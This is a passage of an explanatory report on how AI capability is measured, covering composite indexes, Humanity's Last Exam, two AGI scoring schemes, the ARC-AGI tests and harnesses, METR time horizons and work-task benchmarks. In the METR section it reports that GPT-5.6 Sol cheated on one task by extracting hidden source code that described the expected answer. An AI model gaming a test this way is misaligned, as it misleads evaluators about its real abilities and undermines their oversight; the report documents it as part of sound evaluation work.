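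Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Since only differences between C and D matter, they had to fix the zero point and the units, and they used one benchmark as the reference. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it now builds from 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum.

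GPT-4 scored 126 on this index in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with six for models without reasoning training.

The index seems to capture more than the quirks of its own benchmarks. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) built an index from a different set of benchmarks, and the two indexes correlated at 0.95 across 118 model versions. Ho and colleagues also compared abilities on their scale with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Their scale accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. Release dates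 probably inflate all of these figures, since newer models do better on every measure.

Specialization is also lost in a single number. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests models on images. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialized model may get a low score even if it is excellent in its own field. AlphaFold isn't on the scale because it can't take most of these tests.

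The index's units are harder to interpret than its rankings. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index with IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. The size of each step depends on the assumptions behind the scale, which for the index means the S-shaped curve. A straight line on the index is therefore weak evidence that ability is growing steadily.

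Ho and colleagues also used their scale to look for accelerations in progress. They found that the best models began to improve almost twice as fast around April 2024. But in simulations without any acceleration, their method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, so they recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Scores have risen quickly on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of reasoning across many disciplines. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025), the best score on the full set was 8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. Tools can help with such questions, so the difference between the scores overstates how much the models improved on their own.

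On Ho and colleagues' curve, a second improvement of the same size would raise the score from 74% to about 99%. That is a gain of 25 points, compared with 66 for the first, and it would leave almost no room for a third to show up in the score. The ceiling may be lower than 100% in practice, because some benchmarks have errors in their answer keys.

Rising scores on Humanity's Last Exam are evidence of one kind of breadth, because the questions come from many fields. But they are all exam questions, and a model could answer most of them and still be unable to remember next week what a colleague told it today.

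### An AGI score in ten parts

Correlations can't reveal a weakness that all models share. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores don't vary, so the test can't correlate with anything and drops out of the analysis. The remaining tests might then yield a general factor that explains 90% or more of the variance. Ilić and Gignac also point out that researchers have found general factors in dogs, orangutans and deer, so finding one in AI models is not evidence that they are close to human level. Judging how close they are requires a list of abilities and a comparison with people.

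Hendrycks and colleagues drew up such a list in October 2025. They define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they take their categories from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of research on human test scores. An AI can earn up to ten points in each of ten domains:

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
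| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total more than doubled, but the lowest score stayed at zero. GPT-5 could not retain what it learned from one conversation to the next. The storage tests include recalling the name of someone the AI met yesterday or the ending of a story it read the day before.

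GPT-5 was still broader than GPT-4, which scored zero in four domains. At least ten of the 30 points GPT-5 gained came from vision and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked in these tests. These gains came from adding new kinds of input and output, so they are not evidence that improving a model's reading automatically improves its vision or hearing.

The equal weights matter less than one might expect. If memory storage counted for 30% of the total and the other domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44% instead of 57%. If storage didn't count, it would score 63%. A reader couldn't tell from any of these totals that the model can't store memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even a system with a total of 90% could have this problem, so they recommend reporting the whole profile of domain scores.

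They also describe "capability contortions", in which a strength covers for a weakness. A model with no long-term memory can reread an entire project each time it starts work, because it can take in a very long text at once. This takes a lot of computation, and they think it fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. Letting a model search the internet similarly compensates for its unreliable recall of facts.

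The paper describes tasks for people to grade by hand instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, so anyone can update the scores, but two graders may disagree. The paper scored no model newer than GPT-5, which is now more than a year old, so 57% is a poor guide to current systems. Claude Fable 5 leads GPT-5 by 12 points on Epoch AI's index, which suggests that some domains have improved, but a single index can't show whether memory storage is one of them.

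### Google DeepMind's cognitive profile

Burnell and colleagues published a different scheme in March 2026, also with ten categories, which they call faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and resisting distractions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

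Their protocol has three steps:

1. Test the AI on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that no model can have trained on them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. They should also vary in difficulty and format.
2. Give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults under the same conditions.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of the people the AI outperformed.

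The result is a profile of ten percentiles, one for each faculty, with no overall score. Under this scheme, a system that scores below the median in even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks.

That second standard is much harder to meet than it sounds. If the ten faculties correlate at 0.5 in people, close to the average for human mental tests, and scores follow a normal distribution, only one person in 11 is above the median in all ten. If the faculties were uncorrelated, it would be one in 1,024. An AI that passed would therefore have a more even profile than most people, even if it was only slightly above average in every faculty.

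Burnell and colleagues illustrate their profiles with hypothetical systems, because good tests don't yet exist for every faculty. They want each percentile reported with its uncertainty, since a model can give very different answers when it repeats a task. A poorly designed test may also measure the wrong thing, as when a reasoning test depends on obscure facts and so partly measures memory.

### Do human categories suit machines?

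Both schemes describe AI with categories that psychologists developed for people. The *ADELE technical blog* questions this, noting that psychologists already use different tests for children and adults, and that AI may need different tests from humans.

The statistical studies give some support to this objection. Ilić and Gignac expected four kinds of ability based on the human theory, but their models' scores did not divide that way. Krakauer's two mathematics tests ended up in different groups, and Epoch AI's second component seems to reflect one company's priorities more than any mental faculty. These studies use too few kinds of test to rule out the human categories, but they give little reason to think machines' abilities naturally divide the same way.

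Hendrycks and colleagues reply that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. They acknowledge that their list leaves out abilities such as control of the body, and that their examples are specific to English. Burnell and colleagues go further and expect that some aspects of human cognition will not matter for AI, and that AI will have abilities with no human counterpart. Language models already take in text directly, without seeing or hearing it. Burnell and colleagues would count this as an easier form of reading, and require an AGI to understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it. They call their list a starting point and expect to revise it.

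Like Google DeepMind's levels, their categories concern only what a system can do. A machine does not need anything like human short-term memory as long as it can keep track of information over time. This is a good defense of using the categories to test whether AI can do everything people can do, since that test requires a list of what people can do, even if machines' abilities are organized quite differently. The list is less useful for predicting what a particular machine will be good at next, or for measuring abilities that people lack.

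The hardest cases involve tools. Hendrycks and colleagues think that looking things up masks a model's weak memory. Krakauer thinks that forbidding tools is like testing literate people without letting them write, because so much of human intelligence depends on books and notation. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and give the same tools to the people it is compared with. But they admit that this can change what a test measures. A history quiz, for example, no longer tests memory if the system and the people can both search the internet.

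## Controlled tests of learning in unfamiliar tasks: the ARC-AGI series

The ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure directly how a model handles tasks unlike anything in its training, which exam scores predict poorly. The AI researcher François Chollet released the first test in 2019. ARC Prize, a foundation he started with Mike Knoop, has since released two more.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

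Chollet introduced the first test in his 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence", which separated skill from intelligence. Developers can make a system skilled at almost any single task by using enough training data and computing power, or by writing their own knowledge into the program. AlphaZero's skill at chess, for example, came from millions of practice games. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets.

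Suppose two people each win 60% of their games of an unfamiliar card game, one after 20 practice games and the other after 2,000. They are equally skilled, but the first person needed a hundredth of the practice. If the first person had already spent years playing a very similar game, though, the comparison would be weak evidence of who learns better. A fair test of learning ability has to control for both practice and prior knowledge.

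Legg and Hutter's measure also rewards learning, but it doesn't adjust for what an agent knew at the start. Adjusting for prior knowledge is hard with language models because their training covers so much. At best, test designers can invent tasks that are unlikely to have been in the training data.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the technical report on the newest test, builds on the same idea to define AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. An AI that proves famous theorems after an enormous amount of practice at proofs could still fall well short of that definition.

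### One puzzle and one game

ARC-AGI-1 consists of puzzles on colored grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Each puzzle has a few pairs of grids, a "before" and an "after", and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In a simple puzzle of this kind, the first "before" grid is 3 by 3, with red cells in the top left, top right and bottom middle. The "after" grid is 9 by 9. A solver might reason like this:

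1. The larger grid divides into nine 3-by-3 blocks, one for each cell of the smaller grid.
2. Three of the blocks are exact copies of the smaller grid, and the other six are empty.
3. The copies are in the top left, top right and bottom middle, just where the smaller grid has its red cells. The rule may be to replace each colored cell with a copy of the whole pattern.
4. The second pair has a different pattern, and its copies are in different places. That rules out a simpler rule, in which the copies always go in the same three blocks.
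5. The new grid has five colored cells, so the answer has five copies and 25 colored cells. All 81 cells have to be right.

People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. They need only basic ideas about objects and shapes, not facts or vocabulary. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answers to other puzzles doesn't help. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but often combines several rules in one puzzle, and people take about five minutes to solve one.

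ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with short games, and nobody tells players the rules or how to win. Players see a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors. Depending on the game, they can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until they act.

One game, which players know only by the code tu93, resembles a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra played it in a setup that let the model write and run code:

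1. Astra began with how to move and wrote a program to find routes through the maze.
2. It worked out the rules of combat and put them in another program.
3. It wrote a third program to model how the patrols move.
4. It used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened in the game.

People have to make the same discoveries by trying keys and watching what changes. The first level of each game is easy so that players can learn the controls. In the game ls20, random moves win the first level about once in 355 tries. Later levels require players to combine what they learned earlier.

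### Counting actions

A player who quickly understands a new game can win it in few actions, while one who tries everything needs many. ARC Prize therefore compares the number of actions an AI takes on each level, a, with a human baseline, h:

level score = (h / a)²

An AI that matches the baseline scores 100%, one that takes twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In this invented game with five levels, an AI completes three and gets stuck on the fourth:

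| Level | Weight | Human baseline | AI's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/15 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2/15 | 15 | 30 | 25% |
| 3 | 3/15 | 20 | 80 | 6.25% |
| 4 | 4/15 | 30 | not completed | 0% |
| 5 | 5/15 | 40 | not reached | 0% |

The weighted average is about 11%. The AI's score for the whole test is the average across all games. A cap on each level's score keeps an AI from offsetting its failures with, for example, an exploit that wins one level in two moves.

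ARC Prize stops an AI once it has taken five times as many actions as the typical person. An AI that finished every level just within this limit would still score about 4%, so a score below 1% means it failed most levels.

To set the human baseline, ten members of the public played each game once without instructions. ARC Prize takes the median number of actions among the people who completed each level, so those who gave up don't affect the baseline. A game could qualify for the test even if only two of the ten finished it. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least one person solved each game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48%.

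By that estimate, a score of 100% is well above an average person's. But the testers earned $5 for each game they solved, no matter how many actions they used, so some could probably have played more efficiently if they had tried. OpenAI notes that models don't know how ARC Prize scores them either.

### How the scores rose

| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3 | 0% |
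| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | preview of OpenAI's o3 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with more compute |
| November 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | competition winner | 24% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | competition winner | 91.25% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at launch | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the setup |

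The 0% in 2020 was a language model's score. That year, a specialized program won a competition with about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Over the next four years, AI companies trained much larger language models that scored higher on most benchmarks, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports a score of only 5% for GPT-4o.

The preview of o3, an early reasoning model, scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 within ARC Prize's spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. Models without this kind of reasoning still did poorly on the benchmark in March 2026, so reasoning was probably the main cause of the jump. Practice may also have helped, since ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports OpenAI's statement that the preview's training included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. ARC Prize tested the model on unpublished puzzles,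 so it is unlikely to have memorized the answers, but it had trained on many puzzles in the same format.

ARC-AGI-2 was much harder at first. The winner of the 2025 competition, a team from Nvidia, scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. Competitors had to use limited hardware, and commercial models did better without that restriction. ARC Prize (2025) verified a score of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 per puzzle. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on its own and 54% with software from the startup Poetiq that made it repeatedly check and revise its answers.

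A year later Yi-Chia Chen won the competition with 91.25%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three other teams also passed 85%. A small team could apparently reach a high score by combining known techniques. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard and attributes this to many complementary design and training choices rather than a single breakthrough.

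Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have kept rising since September. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in ARC Prize's standard setup, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%. In the other setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. The best entry in the ARC-AGI-3 competition, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

### How much should a model be allowed to remember?

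Astra's two September scores differ because ARC Prize used two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that sets its memory, tools and number of attempts during a test.

The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. A model loses its private reasoning after each action and can carry forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. The version OpenAI examined in July also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The provider adapter instead uses memory features that a company built for its own models. For Astra, these preserve private reasoning from one action to the next and replace a long history with a summary (compaction).

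OpenAI had tested both features in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored just 7.8%. Its researchers noticed that the model worked out each game afresh at every turn because it couldn't see the plans behind its earlier moves. On the public games, which are easier than the private ones, Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness. With retained reasoning and compaction turned on, it scored 38.3% and produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI reports scores only for the two settings together, so its results don't show which one mattered more.

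Astra's results offer a clue:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Even with reasoning effort set to "none", the adapter raised the score by more than 60 points. If that setting leaves no private reasoning to preserve, most of that gain must come from how the adapter handles the history. The adapter's best run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best run with the standard harness.

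ARC Prize prefers a minimal harness partly because it makes models from different companies comparable, and partly because people can build their own intelligence into a harness. As an extreme example, it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. In a less extreme case, a harness from Duke University, whose developers had worked with three of the public games, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize argues that a future AGI won't need task-specific help.

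The argument for testing the whole system is that people use it as a whole. OpenAI's products keep the model's reasoning and summarize the history, and OpenAI trained its models that way. The human testers could also remember what they were thinking a moment earlier, and it would be odd to test how well a person learns a game by erasing their thoughts after every move and leaving them only brief notes.

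Chollet accepted much of this argument. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He allows general settings that every customer can use and that weren't developed for the test, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

The provider adapter seems to satisfy this rule, but Schema probably doesn't. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Schema in July. Schema has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. Two Claude models together scored 99% on the public games this way, though Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80 with the stronger model and kept the better result. The models could reason well enough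 to win these games, but people had worked out how to organize that reasoning.

Chollet's line may move, because ARC Prize expects the best general ideas from harnesses to end up inside commercial models. Getting a model to write out its reasoning, for example, began as an outside technique and later became part of models such as OpenAI's o1.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. With the memory features turned on, Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games and Astra 98.6% on the harder private ones, both at maximum effort. Astra, the newer model, is therefore much better at these games with either harness. Turning on the memory features makes the comparison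 with people fairer, since people keep their memories, while the standard harness is more useful for comparing companies' models.

### Better learning or better preparation?

Scores could rise because models have become better at learning new tasks, or because companies have prepared them for this kind of task. Good evidence of such preparation exists for the older puzzles.

ARC puzzle files store colors as numbers. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the prompt didn't mention the test or explain which number stood for which color. The model's reasoning still correctly described 3 as green and 6 as magenta, so it had presumably seen many ARC puzzles in training.

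Keeping the test puzzles private does little to prevent training for the test if they closely resemble the public ones. A company can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, few of the private puzzles would require a new idea. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, intentionally or not, but can't tell how much it raised the scores.

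Some very small systems also do surprisingly well on the puzzles. CompressARC has only 76,000 parameters and no training before it sees a puzzle. It learns from each puzzle's examples for about 20 minutes and solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, for a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle.

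By Chollet's standard, these systems use their few examples very efficiently, but CompressARC can only solve grid puzzles. As with chess, narrow programs could do much of a task that had seemed to require general intelligence. A high score on the puzzles is therefore better evidence of broad ability when nobody prepared the model for them.

Preparing for ARC-AGI-3 is harder. ARC Prize published only 25 games and kept 110 private, half for testing commercial models and half for the competition. The private games have mostly different rules from the public ones. With the adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need more exploration than people even after it started winning.

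Memorized solutions can't easily explain that result. OpenAI might have trained Astra on many similar games, which outsiders can't check, but the model would still have had to work out rules it hadn't seen. There is also some evidence from outside the test. OpenAI reports that its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ends. The game is a sequel, so it was not completely unfamiliar.

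Most plausibly, both causes contributed, with preparation mattering more on ARC-AGI-2 and better learning more on ARC-AGI-3. But despite its gain on ARC-AGI-3, Astra got the same score as its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a broad collection of tests, according to The Next Web. Either its improved learning doesn't help with most of those tests or the improvement is specific to small games.

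Counting actions also leaves out other resources used in learning. ARC Prize doesn't count reasoning as an action, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra had also trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Chollet's 2019 definition accounts for such prior experience, unlike the action score. The score supports the claim that Astra needs fewer moves than people to learn a new game, but not that it learns more efficiently in every sense.

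The test also doesn't measure whether learning lasts. People typically finish a game in about eight minutes, and a model can keep everything it needs in its notes for that long without permanently changing its parameters. Frieder's competition entry works this way, storing confirmed rules and failed guesses in files as it plays. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, and an AI could do the same even if it scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

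### After saturation

ARC Prize warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the test would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It repeated the warning in September, when OpenAI used Astra's release to announce an era of AGI. ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress, but pointed out that the test's games are small and predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world.

The warning is consistent with a test of AGI that Chollet proposed in December 2024, which is close to Legg's suggestion. He expected AGI to have arrived when nobody could create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Under that test, saturating one benchmark only means people have to look for such tasks elsewhere. They have had less and less time to do so, as ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years before o3 and ARC-AGI-3 lasted six months if Astra's score with the adapter counts.

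ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will test what the organizers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas. This could change what a low score means. Ordinary people solved the earlier puzzles and games within minutes, so an AI that failed them couldn't do something most people could. If few people can solve the new tasks, a model might fail them and still match the median human.

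## AI on real work tasks compared with its benchmark scores

ARC-AGI-3 games are short and have fixed goals, whereas many jobs involve projects that last for days and clients who may not know exactly what they want. A high score on the games doesn't show how well a model would do such work.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, devised the time horizon, which rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to the person's working time, not the model's. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

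### How METR measures a time horizon

METR uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Contractors with an average of about five years' relevant experience try the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people need 1, 2 and 4 hours, it counts as a two-hour task.
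2. An AI agent tries each task six times, and a program checks the results. Human reviewers look at any runs that might involve cheating and rescore them if necessary.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length.

The curve has this form:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. To find the horizon for any success rate p, METR (2026) turns the formula around:

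horizon = h × (1/p − 1)<sup>1/β</sup>

For 50% success, the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is h. For 80%, the bracket equals ¼. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the 80% horizon is 3 hours. With a flatter curve, where β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is only about 70 minutes.

The success rate is an average over tasks that can differ a lot. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, an agent running GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

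### The latest figures

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it found that the longest horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019. The last two rows come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and within weeks it had reached an estimated 12 hours. She doesn't take that estimate literally, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

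The interval is wide because METR has few long tasks. Only 31 take eight hours or more. METR measured human times for just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. In May 2026 it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Newer models are even harder to measure. In June, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR also tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol that month, but the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

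Some accounts credit GPT-6 Astra with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Readers can't check these figures against METR's list of horizons, because its last dated update was in May, four months before Astra's release. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, so someone may have attributed an older model's figures to Astra.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter.

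Equal steps on METR's scale may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly all equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR's latest update goes beyond tasks that a program can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest evidence on abilities relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people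 at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Is a 50% success rate human-level?

The figures attributed to Astra make a good example of the gap between the two horizons, whichever model they belong to. With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, the curve predicts these success rates:

| Time a person needs | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 95% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
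| 40 hours | 33% |

Someone could truthfully say that this model can do tasks that take a person a day and a half, or that it can't be trusted with tasks that take longer than five minutes. The second claim is less certain because it depends on the shape of the curve far from its middle. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, which would require many more very short tasks and would be very sensitive to a few broken tasks.

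An AI that succeeds on half its attempts can still save time. Suppose a task would take an employee 12 hours, and setting up the AI's attempt and checking the result take one hour in total. If half the attempts fail and the employee then does the work from scratch, the average time is 1 + 0.5 × 12 = 7 hours, a saving of five. If setup and checking take six hours because mistakes are hard to spot, the AI saves no time on average.

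Whether the model is human-level depends on how often people succeed at the same tasks. If METR's contractors succeed at only 60% of 12-hour tasks, a model that succeeds at 50% is close to their level, but if they succeed at 95%, it's far below. The contractors do sometimes fail, but METR calculates a task's length only from their successful attempts. When ErnestScribbler took the failures into account, the models' time horizons rose by 28–47%.

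The contractors also lack an employee's background knowledge. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, who take longer than someone who already knows the project. A model that can do a task that takes a new hire two hours might save an experienced colleague only 20 minutes.

### Paid work as a benchmark

METR's tasks have clear instructions and are checked automatically. Two benchmarks from 2025 use tasks closer to ordinary office and freelance work, and people judge the results.

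OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and mechanical engineers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and the tasks take about seven hours on average. Other experts then compare an AI's result with a professional's without knowing which is which. When GDPval launched in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, equaled or beat the professional in just under 48% of comparisons. By December, OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2.

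OpenAI has not reported a GDPval score for Astra (EconoTimes, 2026). The gap is awkward because the company's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work.

The Remote Labor Index reported a very different result in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, such as animations, architectural plans and video games. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, succeeded at 2.5% of the projects, or about six. That figure is more than a year old and probably far too low for current systems.

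The two benchmarks appeared within weeks of each other, so better models can't explain the difference between 48% on GDPval and 2.5% on the freelance projects. These projects were longer, averaging about 29 hours, and many needed unusual file types or specialist design software. An agent could fail by producing a corrupted file or leaving out part of the project. GDPval's tasks mostly end in a document, spreadsheet or presentation, which suits language models better.

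GDPval also supplies the instructions and reference files at the start. It largely doesn't test whether a model can work out what a client needs, ask for missing information and respond to criticism, as employees often have to. A score of 71% therefore doesn't mean that a model could do 71% of a professional's job.

### Epoch AI's own assignments

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Epoch has less reason than an AI company to choose tasks that make the models look good, and it knows what good work on these tasks looks like.

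Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index therefore did not reflect a 17-point difference on the work its own publisher cares about. The scoring rule also matters a lot. Fable 5.2's work looks nearly good enough when graders give partial credit, but none of it met the stricter standard of needing no more work.

On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This preference makes the other weaknesses harder to fix, because a model that can't tell which of two reports is better won't gain much from reviewing its own drafts.

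Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. Epoch AI is a single research group with high standards, so its results may not apply to a company that wants routine reports. A new hire might also fall short of Epoch AI's standard for employees on some of these tasks.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI has much more data, from work its researchers gave to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%.

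The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026) also draws this contrast in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

The rise since March is hard to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 70% of the tasks that suit them and 10% of the rest. If 22% of the delegated tasks suit them, their overall success rate is 23%. If researchers learn to delegate better and that share rises to 60%, the success rate is 46%, even though the agents haven't improved. OpenAI's models did improve between March and October, so the rise probably reflects both better models and better delegation. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's mix of tasks also changed.

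Success can also be hard to define. OpenAI's September report left uncertain outcomes out of its success charts, according to The Rundown AI. If 40 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are uncertain, leaving out the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. OpenAI's report also found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention.

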